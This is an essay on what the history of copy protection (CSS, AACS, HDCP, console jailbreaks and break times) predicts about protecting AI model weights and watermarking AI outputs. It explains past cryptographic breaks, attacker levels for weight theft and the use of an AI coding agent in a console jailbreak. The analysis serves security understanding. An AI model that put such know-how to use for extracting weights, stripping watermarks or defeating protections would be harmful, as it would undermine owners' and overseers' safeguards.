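# What the history of copy protection predicts about protecting model weights and watermarking AI outputs

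## What is being protected, and from whom?

Copy protection is any technical measure meant to stop people copying or using a digital work without permission. Ross Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, traces the demand for it to the first cheap microcomputers. In 1976 Bill Gates complained in an open letter that fewer than a tenth of microcomputer users had paid for Microsoft's BASIC, and over the next decade software houses tried to make customers pay by using measures such as doctored disk sectors and plug-in hardware keys. Makers of console games, films and music faced similar problems. The best-known form of copy protection today is digital rights management (DRM), which encrypts a work and lets only approved software or devices decrypt it, under rules that the seller sets. People defeat copy protection either with a crack, which changes the protected work to remove or disable its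 protection, or with a bypass, which leaves the protection in place but keeps it from working.

AI developers face two problems that look alike. They want to keep others from copying the models they train, and some of them put hidden marks in their models' outputs so that people can later recognise them as machine-made. Copy protection has a forty-year history of being broken. Whether that history predicts failure for both efforts depends on who the attackers are, what resources they have, and what the owner has already given them.

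### The customer holds the key

When a seller rents out a film online, it encrypts the film with a content key and puts the encrypted file on a server, where anyone can download it without doing harm. When a customer pays, a second server sends out a licence. The licence contains the content key, encrypted with a key that belongs to that customer's player, and a list of what the customer may do with the film. The player decrypts the content key, uses it to decrypt the film and sends the pictures to the screen. Microsoft's and Apple's systems work roughly like this, and in both the seller has to trust the player to follow the licence.

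But the player runs on the customer's machine. To show the film, the machine must hold the key and then the decrypted pictures, and the owner of an ordinary computer can inspect its memory, run its programs one step at a time and alter them. The seller therefore has to supply the key and can only try to hide it. This is the trusted-client problem. In *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (2004), the writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow explained it to Microsoft's researchers by comparing DRM with ordinary cryptography, which has a sender, a receiver and an attacker. In DRM, he pointed out, the receiver is also the attacker, and the seller must give this person the scrambled film, the method of scrambling and the key.

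The problem persists. *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*, by the research company Security Explorations, describes how the company recovered content keys from the software version of Microsoft's PlayReady DRM on Windows 10 and 11 and used them to decrypt high-definition films from the broadcaster Canal+. Many PCs can protect the keys in dedicated hardware instead, but users can switch that feature off, and none of the streaming services the company tested required it.

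The argument shows that a break is possible, but not that it is easy. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* (2000) that any countermeasure works against the average user and none works against a skilled attacker, but he allowed that secure hardware might delay professionals for a few years. A key sealed in a chip is much harder for the customer to extract than a key in a program. Hardware still can't stop people from re-recording whatever they can see or hear, a limit known as the analog hole. The only complete protection is never to hand over the thing being protected. Anderson notes that hobbyists with debugging tools always broke the protection eventually unless the vendor kept some critical part of the program where they could not copy it, such as on a company server or, later, in the cloud.

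### Secrecy, control of use, and marking

"Protection" covers several aims, and the trusted-client problem affects some much more than others. Doctorow (2005), in *DRM talk for HP research*, made the main distinction using the example of a shopper who sends a credit-card number to an online store. The shopper wants to keep the number secret from eavesdroppers but doesn't try to control what the store does with it. A film seller has the odder aim of letting the customer have and use the film but not copy it. A third aim is marking, in which the owner may let copies circulate but hides a signal in them so that someone can recognise the work later. If the signal differs from copy to copy, it is a forensic mark, and the owner can use it to find out whose copy leaked.

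Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run the model. Most customers never hold them, because they send questions to the developer's data centre and get answers back. Weights that stay in the data centre are a secret to be kept from outsiders, like a credit card number, and customers are among the outsiders. Once a developer installs the same weights on hardware that someone else controls, the aim becomes controlling how they are used, as it is for a film seller. Customers can also train another model on the answers, which is called distillation and copies some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights.

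An output watermark is a hidden statistical or visual signal that a developer places in AI-generated text, images, audio or video so that a detector can recognise it. This is a form of marking, and it only partly fits the trusted-client problem. The person who wants to remove the mark has the marked file, but the developer doesn't have to give them a key, because reading a text doesn't require one. The attacker also doesn't need to recover a secret, only to damage the signal enough that the detector misses it.

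### Break once, run everywhere

How strong copy protection needs to be depends on the threat. If the seller is worried about casual copying among friends, a lock that frustrates most people most of the time is good enough. If the worry is that one copy will reach a file-sharing network and spread from there, a single capable customer is enough to defeat the whole scheme. In *DRM, and the First Rule of Security Analysis*, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten argued that advocates of DRM overlooked this difference when they said that few customers own a debugger or know how to use one. He complained that the industry described the danger as file sharing but designed its protection to stop casual copying.

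Four Microsoft employees gave the fullest account of that second danger. Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the networks and technologies through which people share digital content, from hand-carried floppy disks to Napster, the music-sharing service of 1999. They started from three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed work in a form that permits copying.
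2. Users will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

The first assumption implies that every protection system leaks popular material, either because some users are experts or because the work gets out before anyone protects it. The other two imply that the leaked copy then reaches everyone who wants it. Later users don't need the first attacker's skill. As Doctorow put it, they only need to know how to use a search engine.

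The phrase "break once, run everywhere" describes this situation, in which one successful attack serves every later user with almost no further effort. Biddle and David Wagner argued over it in 2002 on a cryptography mailing list, where Biddle was defending Palladium, Microsoft's plan for security hardware in PCs. Biddle argued that each machine would have its own key, so an attack on one machine would reveal nothing about the secrets on another. Wagner (2002), in the thread *Cryptogram: Palladium Only for DRM*, replied that this would not comfort a record company, because someone who extracts a song from one machine can send it around the world without needing the keys on any other. Wagner was right about songs, but Biddle's defence holds for a secret that exists on only one machine, such as a person's private documents.

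Biddle and colleagues concluded that free copies compete with paid ones, an unusual commercial argument to come from inside Microsoft. A song locked with DRM is less useful than the same song from a file-sharing network, so a stronger lock can drive customers away, and a vendor would probably earn more by selling unprotected files. Anderson's history of software partly supports this, since even people with paid licences often sought cracked versions, which were easier to back up and often more reliable.

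Their argument is narrower than its reputation suggests, and they stated two limits themselves. First, a lock's value depends on the network around it. If copies reached everyone instantly, even sophisticated DRM would be useless, whereas among small, isolated circles of friends even a weak scheme would work well. Real networks fall in between, and the three assumptions do not determine how long the first extraction takes or how fast copies spread. Second, by "widely distributed" they meant works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and they expressly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. Weights in a data centre are an industrial secret, so the first assumption does not cover them until somebody gets them out.

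### When a break pays

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. Suppose *n* people would use an unprotected copy, each of them gains *v* from having it, and each must spend *c* to get it and make it work. Call *c* the repeat cost. Let *F* be the first-break cost, meaning the skill, time and money it takes to defeat the protection once. A break pays when

*n*(*v* − *c*) > *F*.

Pay television provides real numbers for part of this. In the 1990s the British pirate Chris Cary paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer the smartcard that unlocked Sky's satellite channels, then sold forged cards through a front company in Ireland. Anderson says subscriptions at the time usually cost less than $20 a month, so a year of free viewing was worth at most about $240. If making and delivering a forged card cost $40, an illustrative figure, the left side reaches *F* at 525 customers.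 Sky had millions of subscribers who were potential buyers.

An owner can try to change each term. Better engineering raises *F*. Lawsuits raise *c*, especially for companies, which Biddle and colleagues expected to mostly obey the law and police their own networks. Cheap, convenient legal supply lowers *v*, while irritating protection raises it, which restates the Darknet paper's commercial point. Wagner's reply to Biddle concerns *c*. A unique key in every machine makes the attack harder to repeat, but nobody has to repeat it if the song is already online.

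The inequality measures the incentive to break a protection. The owner's loss is different, because many people who take a free copy would never have bought one. The inequality also adds up the users' gains, although someone else may have to pay *F*. A pirate recovers the money through sales, while a hobbyist who gives the crack away recovers nothing but may still do it if curiosity or prestige is worth more to them than the effort. A protection can therefore fail even when *n*(*v* − *c*) is tiny.

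### Who attacks

Hobbyists of this kind did much of the early cracking. Anderson recalls that many removed protection for sport and raced to put unprotected versions online after a product's launch. Stronger protection may attract them, and Anderson notes in the 2008 edition of his chapter that unprotected code is less of a challenge. Commercial pirates want revenue, and speed matters to them too. A forger of pay-TV cards with a 99% correct copy after three weeks would wipe out a rival who needed three months for a better one. Commercial pirates can make large sums. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington charged three men as leaders of Team Xecuter, a group it accused of selling devices to hack the Nintendo Switch and other consoles. The US government's IPR Center (2022) put the group's revenue from such devices in the tens of millions of dollars.

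Insiders have a different advantage, since the owner has already given them access. Byers, Cranor and colleagues (2003) looked for 312 popular films on file-sharing networks and found 285 copies, covering 183 of the films. About 77% of the copies appeared to come from people inside the industry. Of the films already out on DVD, only 5% had first appeared online after the DVD went on sale. The DVD's encryption was therefore irrelevant in most cases, because the film had leaked before any customer could buy the disc. The low figure is not evidence that the encryption worked, since it had been broken in 1999. For an insider, *F* is mostly the risk of dismissal or prosecution, and motives range from money to a grudge.

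Competitors want a rival's work without doing it themselves, or want the rival to fail. They appear occasionally in the history of copy protection, in disputes over programmers who changed employers and may have taken code with them, and in lawsuits between pay-TV operators who accused one another of hacking. States are nearly absent from that history, since a film studio had no reason to plan for an intelligence service that wanted its films.

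States are among the main threats to model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, grades attackers by their resources, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale. The lowest level is one person with some expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. It includes many hobbyist hackers, although a dollar budget understates the resources of people who work unpaid in their spare time. The middle level has ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million, and includes criminal groups and industrial spies. Insiders have much less money and expertise than these outside groups but much more access, and RAND put them at the same level because a robust defence against them takes a comparable investment. Leading state-sponsored groups can spend $10 million and a year of work by 100 people on one operation.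 A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states might employ 1,000 people for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

For such attackers, *n* can be 1. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of their day, while running a stolen model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief also needs the model's architecture, which RAND judged harder to keep secret than the weights. On those figures, a single thief able to use the model could justify an *F* of tens of millions of dollars, even if no one else used the copy. *F* may also be lower than it looks, since a state that already has hacking tools and staff pays only the added cost of one more operation. A state or competitor that stole weights for its own advantage would have a strong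 reason not to share them, so the theft might not lead to the public spread of copies that exposed the failures of copy protection.

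## How long did copy protection usually hold?

The usual measure of how long copy protection held is the time to first break, which runs from a product's release to the first public defeat of its protection. It relies on public breaks because those kept private mostly went unrecorded. For the consoles, phones and other locked devices of the 2000s, the time to first break was typically a few months, though some systems lasted for years. The figure often depends on what counts as a break.

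### Forty years of dates

In the 1980s most software for home computers came on floppy disks, and publishers protected it by making disks that ordinary copying tools could not reproduce. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* describes programs that checked for a master disk with strange formatting, or even with holes the publisher had burned in it with a laser. By 1981 owners of the Apple II could buy Locksmith, a program that copied many protected disks bit by bit. Publishers varied their schemes from title to title and hobbyists removed them one at a time, so no single figure describes how long protection held in this period.

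The breaks in film and music protection are easier to date. DVDs went on sale in Japan in November 1996, encrypted with the Content Scramble System (CSS), and in October 1999 a program called DeCSS let anyone decrypt them. Apple's iTunes store opened in April 2003 with a DRM called FairPlay. By November, a program called QTFairUse could save the songs after Apple's own player had decrypted them. AACS, the encryption on Blu-ray discs and the rival HD DVDs, reached shops in spring 2006. That December, a hacker released BackupHDDVD, which decrypted HD DVDs. It is less clear when to count HDCP, which encrypts the signal on the cable between a player and a screen, as broken. Intel published the specification in 2000 and cryptographers published a serious weakness in 2001, but nobody posted the master key until September 2010. Netflix began streaming in 4K in April 2014, and a pirated 4K episode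 of *Breaking Bad* appeared in August 2015.

The fullest data are on devices that run only software their makers approve. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, by the programmer Michael Steil (2010), updates a slide from a 2007 hackers' conference and lists thirteen such devices with the time each took to break. *Breaking the console*, by the engineer Sergio Prado, gives some dates for consoles outside Steil's list. Dozens of "modchip" designs, small chips that make a console accept copied discs, appeared within a year of the first PlayStation's launch, and researchers broke the original Switch's start-up code in 2018. Hackers posted the first public exploit of the PlayStation 5's kernel, the core of its operating system, in October 2022. The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 and lasted until the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack in March 2026 (Windows Report, *Xbox One Security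 Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*, 2026). Nintendo's Switch 2, on sale since June 2025, is the latest console to be hacked (TechSpot, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering*, 2026).

| System | Released | First public break | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy-disk schemes | from the late 1970s | varied by title; copying programs on sale by 1981 | Locksmith; *Copyright and DRM* |
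| PlayStation | 1994 | within 12 months | Prado |
| DVD (CSS) | November 1996 | October 1999 (about 3 years) | DeCSS |
| HDCP | 2000 | 2001 (weakness); September 2010 (master key) | the published analysis; the posted key |
| dbox2, a German pay-TV receiver | 2000 | after 3 months | Steil |
| GameCube | 2001 | after 12 months | Steil |
| Xbox | 2001 | after 4 months | Steil |
| iPod | 2001 | in under 12 months | Steil |
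| iTunes songs (FairPlay) | April 2003 | November 2003 (7 months) | QTFairUse |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | after 6 months | Steil |
| PlayStation Portable (PSP) | 2004 | after 2 months | Steil |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | after 12 months | Steil |
| HD DVD and Blu-ray (AACS) | spring 2006 | December 2006, on HD DVD (about 9 months) | BackupHDDVD |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | after about 4 years | Steil |
| Wii | 2006 | after 1 month | Steil |
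| Apple TV | 2007 | after 2 weeks | Steil |
| iPhone | 2007 | after 11 days | Steil |
| iPad | 2010 | after 1 day | Steil |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 (12 years 4 months) | Windows Report |
| Netflix in 4K | April 2014 | August 2015 (16 months) | the pirated episode |
| Switch | 2017 | 2018 (about a year) | Prado |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 (23 months) | the posted exploit |
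| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 (16 months) | TechSpot |

### The typical time

Steil had times for twelve of his thirteen devices: 1 day, 11 days, 2 weeks, 1 month, then 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 12, 12 and 48 months. The median is 3.5 months, halfway between the sixth and seventh values. The uncertain entries change it little. The list counts the iPod as 12 months, but Steil knew only that it was hacked in less time than that. If hackers needed two months or less, the median would be 2.5 months. He put a question mark against the thirteenth device, the PlayStation 2. Whatever its time, including it would leave the median between 3 and 4 months.

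If we add the Xbox One instead, the median of the thirteen times is 4 months. The longest time rises from 48 months to 148, and the mean rises from about 8 months to 19. The median fairly describes what happened to a typical locked device, but it hardly changes when the best performer is added. For an owner who wants to know whether protection can last for years, the longest times and the reasons for them are more useful.

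Another reason not to treat the 3.5-month median as a forecast is that the twelve devices were not separate trials. The iPad ran the iPhone's operating system, which hackers had been taking apart for three years, so the single day it lasted is weak evidence of how long a new design would hold. The film and music systems also lasted longer than the device median. FairPlay held for seven months, AACS for nine, Netflix's 4K streams for sixteen, and CSS for three years. These are famous cases and not a sample, so their median would mean little, but they count against the idea that every DRM system fell within weeks.

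### What counts as a break

There are at least three defensible answers to how long the Switch 2's protection held. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* reports that the developer David Buchanan ran his own code on the console almost immediately. His exploit worked only at the level of an ordinary program, not the kernel, and he said it had no practical purpose. Notebookcheck explains that such an exploit lets developers run code inside one app's sandbox, a walled-off area of the system, but does not let them run pirated games or replace the console's firmware, its built-in system software.

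Sixteen months after launch, the researcher Sammy Hajhamid published ns2jb, the first public jailbreak of the Switch 2 (a method that gives users control the maker withholds). He used it to run unapproved software and add new characters to *Mario Kart World*. But Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, points out that it could not run copied games. If only piracy counts as failure, Nintendo's protection had still not failed in public. By other definitions, it had lasted one day or sixteen months.

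The jailbreak did not last either. It vanished whenever the console lost power, and it depended on a programming app, SmileBASIC 4, which soon disappeared from Nintendo's online shop in the United States and Europe. According to *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026), Nintendo then closed the underlying hole in a firmware update on 10 November, 19 days after Hajhamid published. Consoles that install the update are locked again. A list of first breaks would show only "October 2026", which would lead readers to think the console had been open ever since.

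It is also hard to say when the PlayStation 3's protection failed, and the possible dates are further apart. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz got into its hypervisor, the layer of software that controls everything else, but his approach did not lead to a working hack. In August an Australian company announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let the console run copied games, and Sony soon blocked it with an update. In December a group called fail0verflow presented a method that Sony could hardly fix. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* explains that the overhaul needed to secure the console again would have made existing games unplayable. Depending on which event counts, the protection lasted between 38 and 49 months. Steil wrote "about three and a half years" in his text and four years in his table.

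The hackers who made the final break count from a later date. In *Console Hacking 2010*, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) changed the four years in Steil's table to 12 months. They count from September 2009 because until then every PlayStation 3 came with an option to install Linux, the free operating system, so hobbyists who wanted to run their own programs had little reason to attack the console. Sony then left the option out of a new model and later removed it from the old ones.

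The hackers had an interest in telling the story that way, since it put the blame on Sony. Commenters on Steil's article objected that the company behind PSJailbreak was plainly selling piracy, and that such a product must have taken months to develop. Still, the final break favours the hackers' account. Each of Sony's digital signatures should have used a different number, but Prado notes that they all used the same one. This fatal error was in the console's published software for years before anyone announced it, so at least part of the four years that the protection held reflects how little people were looking.

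Steil's figures also record when hobbyists could first run their own software, and they leave out an earlier hack of the Xbox 360's disc drive that let it play copied games. A commenter defending the table called this a completely separate hack that perhaps deserved its own row. Leaving it out was reasonable for Steil's purpose, because he was trying to show that hackers mostly wanted Linux and hobbyist programs. For a history of copy protection, the drive hack is the one that matters, and the 12 months in his table overstate how long Microsoft kept copied games off the console.

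### One version, one machine or every copy

The date of a break doesn't show how much damage it did. DeCSS worked on the DVDs that people already owned. The flaw in the original Switch affected every console with the first version of its main chip, and because the faulty code was permanently built into the chip, Nintendo could remove it only by changing the chip in later models. The first jailbreak of iOS 26, the iPhone operating system that Apple released in September 2025, was much more limited. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reports that it took 326 days and covered only versions 26.0 and 26.0.1 on devices with A12 or A13 chips, designs from 2018 and 2019. Comparing those 326 days with the first iPhone's 11 understates the improvement, since iOS 26 on newer chips was still unbroken when the jailbreak came out.

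Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One is permanent, but it has to be carried out on each console's hardware because it works by disturbing the voltage supplied to the processor at exact moments. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes it as limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use. The repeat cost *c* in the earlier inequality therefore stays high for anyone who wants to unlock their own machine.

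The games are still at risk because, according to the account Schneier quotes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the attack also gives access to the security processor, so games and firmware can be decrypted. As with Wagner's songs, one patient person with one modified console can produce files that other people can copy without modifying any hardware, although they would still need something to run them on.

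The date for the Xbox One is also open to dispute. Prado mentions public work from 2024 that exploited the kernel of one of the operating systems on both the Xbox One and its successor, the Xbox Series. If that counts as the first break, the Xbox One held out for ten or eleven years instead of twelve, still by far the longest of any console on the list.

### Breaks nobody announced, and systems nobody broke

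Public dates overstate how long protection held against the people most able to defeat it. In *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, the group fail0verflow admitted that it had been wary of publishing its Switch exploit in case people used it mainly for piracy. It published partly because the flaw was so obvious that several people had already found it independently, and a piracy group might have released an exploit first. So for some time, an unknown number of people could break a console that still appeared secure in the public record. Similarly, in October 2026 a developer demonstrated what appeared to be a kernel exploit on PlayStation 5 firmware that Sony had just issued to stop an earlier one, but kept the method private.

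A list of break times omits systems that nobody has broken, which distorts the record in the opposite direction. Steil avoided this in the 2007 slide by listing the PlayStation 3 as "not yet". Statisticians call such an entry censored, meaning that the true time is unknown but longer than the time observed so far. Dropping the entry would discard the evidence that the console had lasted 13 months, and entering 13 months as its break time would record a break that had not happened.

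Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, keeps the partial information. The usual estimate, named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, goes through the break times in order. At each one it divides the number of systems that broke, *d*, by the number still unbroken and under observation just before, *n*. The estimated share of systems that survive past time *t* is the product of all the steps up to then:

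*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

A censored system counts in *n* for as long as somebody has watched it, and then leaves without counting as a break.

In 2007, Steil had usable figures for how long protection had lasted on eleven devices. Ten had been broken within 12 months, and the eleventh, the PlayStation 3, was still unbroken. The estimated chance of protection lasting more than a year is therefore one in eleven, or 9%, but it falls to zero if the PlayStation 3 is left out. The 9% figure is rough because the sample is tiny, but it was closer to the truth than zero, since the PlayStation 3 lasted about three more years.

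The method matters more when the unbroken device is new. For example, we could add to Steil's twelve devices from 2010 an imaginary thirteenth that is still unbroken after five months on sale. Seven of the thirteen were broken within four months, so the share surviving at that point is 6/13, or 46%. The new device leaves the count at five months, so five devices remain at risk when the Nintendo DS is broken at six months, and the share surviving drops to 6/13 × 4/5, or 37%. Ignoring the new device would give 33%, and recording it as broken at five months would give 31%.

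This calculation assumes that an unbroken system faces the same future risk as others that have lasted as long. For copy protection that assumption is often wrong, because hackers choose their targets. Steil explains that the GameCube's security was rather weak and that it lasted a year because much of the hacking community was busy with the more powerful Xbox. Anderson gives an older example from 1981, when he worked for a company whose stock-control program displayed a fault message every few months until the customer phoned for a password. A customer who understood the mechanism could have defeated it easily, and a hobbyist might have needed only an afternoon. But the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who just made the call, so the scheme worked for years.

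How long a protection lasted doesn't show whether it was strong or merely neglected unless we also know whether capable people tried to break it. There is some evidence that they tried with the Xbox One. Gaasedelen said it had remained unhacked for years despite attempts by researchers, which makes its twelve years more impressive than the GameCube's one year. Neglect also explains part of the link Steil drew between better security and longer survival. The iPhone checked signatures both at start-up and on the programs it ran, but it was broken in 11 days because a great many people wanted to get into it.

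The record also leaves out sellers who gave up on technical protection, as most makers of mass-market software had by the late 1980s. Anderson's reasons include the certainty that protection would be broken, the trouble it caused with backups, interference between protected programs from different publishers, and antivirus software that treated their odd behaviour as a warning sign. Many schemes that would probably have been broken quickly therefore never reached the market, so later lists lean towards products whose makers thought protection was worth paying for.

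### Consoles and streaming at the end of 2026

The protection on every current console is partly broken, and the PlayStation 5 is in the worst position. At the end of September 2026, hackers released Relapse, an exploit that works on firmware 7.00 to 13.60 on both the standard console and the Pro (Connor, 2026, *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked*). Most consoles in shops at the time ran firmware in that range. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reports that unlocked machines were already running *Marvel's Wolverine*, released on 15 September. Relapse doesn't work on newer firmware, and new games usually require an update, so owners have to choose between playing the latest games legally and keeping their machine unlocked.

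At the end of 2025, somebody published a set of the PlayStation 5's boot keys, which are secrets built into the chip, so Sony cannot patch the problem. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* explains that the leak did not unlock the console by itself but makes further attacks easier. A table of first breaks leaves out events like this because they have no immediate visible effect. The PlayStation 4 has had several software exploits since 2013, but Prado knew of no widely documented public break of the hardware that checks its start-up code.

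Streaming is harder to assess from outside. Services commonly require a device to keep its keys in dedicated hardware before sending it a 4K stream. The Security Explorations work on Microsoft's PlayReady involved the software version and high-definition films, so it does not show that the hardware version has failed. But pirate groups have put out 4K copies of many streamed films and series since that first episode in 2015, so some part of the chain keeps failing, whether the keys, the device or the cable to the screen. The groups seldom explain their methods, since a service that learns which device leaked can stop trusting its keys. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a copy's release date when the protection was broken, and a service may well have closed several holes that the public never heard about.

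The later record suggests that consoles have come to take longer to break, though in 2007 Steil thought the times were getting shorter because more people were interested in hacking. The seven consoles and handhelds in his list, released between 2001 and 2006, took a median of 6 months to break. The four later ones with dates here, the Xbox One, the Switch, the PlayStation 5 and the Switch 2, took a median of about 20 months, and none took much less than a year. Four consoles are not many, and the dates depend on the choices described above, but the difference is probably too large to be an accident of counting. One would also expect machines to take longer to break when they check every program they run and can receive fixes over the internet.

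By contrast, patches released after the first break may now hold for less time than they used to. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) explains that hackers used to need months to find a new hole after a maker patched the last one, so jailbreaks worked only on consoles with outdated firmware. Relapse, however, reached a version that Sony had released as recently as July. Hawking wonders whether AI coding assistants are responsible but admits that nobody can tell without asking the hackers. AI did help with the Switch 2, where Hajhamid had OpenAI's coding agent Codex do much of the work. His equipment let Codex send commands to the console, see the picture, and press the power button with a Bluetooth switch-flicker whenever it crashed the machine.

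The jailbreak took about two weeks. Most of the older times date from when a few skilled people had to do that work by hand in their spare time and could attack only one or two consoles at once. If agents can do much of it for them, the first kind of safety to disappear will be the GameCube's, which came from those people being busy with other consoles.

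## How were the protections broken?

DVD encryption had a weak cipher, a badly hidden key and a design that depended on staying secret, faults that later systems had one at a time. The DVD break is also the best documented, because prosecutors and film studios took people to court over it.

### A weak cipher and a badly hidden key

The DVD system, CSS, used keys in layers. A title key encrypted the film, a disk key encrypted the title key, and each disc carried about 400 copies of the disk key, each encrypted with a different player key. Every licensed player held at least one player key, so it could decrypt a copy of the disk key, then the title key, then the film. *DVD Encryption Broken* (Schneier, 1999) pointed out that anyone who obtained a single player key could decrypt every DVD. Hundreds of manufacturers held licences, according to the federal court ruling in *Universal City Studios,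 Inc. v. Reimerdes* (S.D.N.Y. 2000), and each had to keep its keys hidden from its own customers.

*Jon Johansen Court Decision* (Oslo first instance court, 2003) reconstructs the break from chat logs. On 11 September 1999, Jon Lech Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, was discussing with someone called "mdx" how to find a player that protected its keys badly. By 22 September, a third person, "the nomad", had the decryption code, which came from reverse engineering Xing's software player. *DVD Piracy Program Propagates On The Net* (Miles and Kanellos, 1999) reported that this player lacked the encryption that protected most such programs. Johansen combined the nomad's code with another programmer's code for the check between disc drive and player, added a user interface, and released the result as DeCSS on 6 October.

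DeCSS relied on Xing's player key, and its makers expected the licensing body to withdraw that key. New discs would then leave out the copy of the disk key meant for Xing's players, and DeCSS would not open them. Johansen had uploaded the program's source code by mistake, and he quickly deleted it because it would have shown whose key he was using. But the day after the release, a stranger named Brian Demsky told Johansen that he, Demsky, had written a program to find the other player keys. By 9 October Demsky had sent him about 400 of them, so withdrawing Xing's key would no longer have helped.

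The short key made this possible. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Someone with one valid player key can recover a disc's disk key, then try values for another player key until one unlocks the same disk key. *CSS key generation analysis* (1999), a post to a mailing list for Linux programmers, described a new player key as only one 40-bit function away from an old one.

The cipher was also much weaker than its key length implied. It produced two streams of bytes, one from the first two bytes of the key and one from the other three, and added them. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) showed that an attacker who knew six bytes of the sum needed to guess only the first two key bytes, which have 65,536 possible values. For each guess, the attacker could subtract the first stream, work out the second, and check the result against the remaining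 bytes.

Each disc also carried a value that let the player check it had the right disk key. Stevenson found that he could work back from this value to the disk key in about 2²⁵ steps, some 33,000 times fewer than trying every key. This took less than 18 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium III, an ordinary PC processor of the time. The attack needed no player key, so CSS would have failed even if every manufacturer had sealed its keys in hardware. In *More on CSS* (1999), Stevenson worried about films released early to airlines, since a decrypted disc would give pirates a digital master.

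Anderson had heard that the designers were given two weeks, 3,000 logic gates and a 40-bit limit required by American export rules. In the 2008 edition of *Copyright and DRM*, he found it curious that the system lasted three years.

Schneier argued that a strong cipher would not have saved CSS, because of the trusted-client problem. He was right about the first break, since DeCSS used a key taken from Xing's player. But a strong cipher would have stopped Demsky from finding the other keys, and the licensing body could then have withdrawn Xing's key. Anderson doubted that it would ever have dared to withdraw a large electronics firm's key, because millions of honest customers would have had to buy new players. But Xing's player was a program, so its users could have downloaded a replacement.

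### Keys in a computer's memory

AACS, the system for HD DVD and Blu-ray, corrected both faults. It used AES, a published standard cipher, and it could shut out a single player instead of a manufacturer's whole range.

According to *Copyright and DRM*, each AACS player holds 256 device keys, and each disc contains a block of data that the player uses to combine them into a "processing key". The processing key unlocks a key for that title, which leads to the key that encrypts the film. Players share some device keys with others in a tree-like arrangement. If hackers publish one player's keys, the studios can issue a new block from which every player except that one can derive the processing key.

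Hackers read the keys from the memory of PCs running software players instead of attacking AES. The keys had to be in memory while a film played. Hackers first published keys to individual titles, then processing keys, which did far more damage because many publishers had apparently used the same one for all their discs. Each leaked processing key unlocked everything published until the next key change, and hackers had little trouble finding the replacement.

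Revocation could not restore protection to discs already sold, because the block that excludes a compromised player is part of the disc and a studio can't alter it after the sale. If hackers publish a processing key in March and the studios change it in June, every disc made with the old key, including those pressed between March and June, can be decrypted permanently. Discs made with the new key are protected only until someone finds that key too.

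Revocation suits broadcasting better. Eurocrypt, a pay-TV system, arranged its subscribers' keys in a similar tree, and an operator with ten million customers could send a new master key to everyone except a known pirate in fewer than fifty messages. The pirate's card could not decrypt later broadcasts. Anyone who had recorded earlier programmes could keep them, but the operator was mainly selling new matches and films, whereas a studio keeps selling old discs for years.

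### A master secret that forty devices reveal

HDCP protects video on its way from a player to a screen. A central authority gives each device a public key, which it shares with any device it connects to, and a private key, which it keeps secret. The authority calculates the private keys from the public ones using a table of numbers called the master secret. When a player and a screen connect, each combines its private key with the other's public key. Both get the same number, which the player uses to encrypt the video and the screen uses to decrypt it.

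The calculation was linear, meaning that it used only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. A miniature version with made-up numbers shows why that was a mistake. Let each public key be a pair (*a*, *b*), and let the authority calculate the private key as

(3*a* + 5*b*, 5*a* + 2*b*).

The master secret is the set of multipliers 3, 5, 5 and 2. A player with public key (1, 0) gets the private key (3, 5), and a screen with public key (0, 1) gets (5, 2). To compute their shared number, each device multiplies each entry of its private key by the matching entry of the other's public key and adds the results. The player gets 3×0 + 5×1 = 5, and the screen gets 5×1 + 2×0 = 5.

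Suppose a third device has the public key (1, 1). Its private key is (8, 7), the sum of the other two private keys. Somebody who has taken the player and the screen apart can therefore work out the third device's private key without touching it. In this example, the player's and the screen's private keys, written side by side, are the master secret.

HDCP's public keys have 40 entries instead of two, so an attacker needs about 40 devices. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues (2001) found in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that an attacker could recover the master secret from 40 key pairs in a few seconds, as long as none of the public keys was a combination of the others. An attacker with the master secret could listen in on any two devices or impersonate either of them. The attacker could also make new keys that were not on any revocation list, so the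 authority could not respond by banning them. Crosby had listed possible remedies in an earlier note, including never issuing more than 39 public keys and replacing the linear calculation with a nonlinear one.

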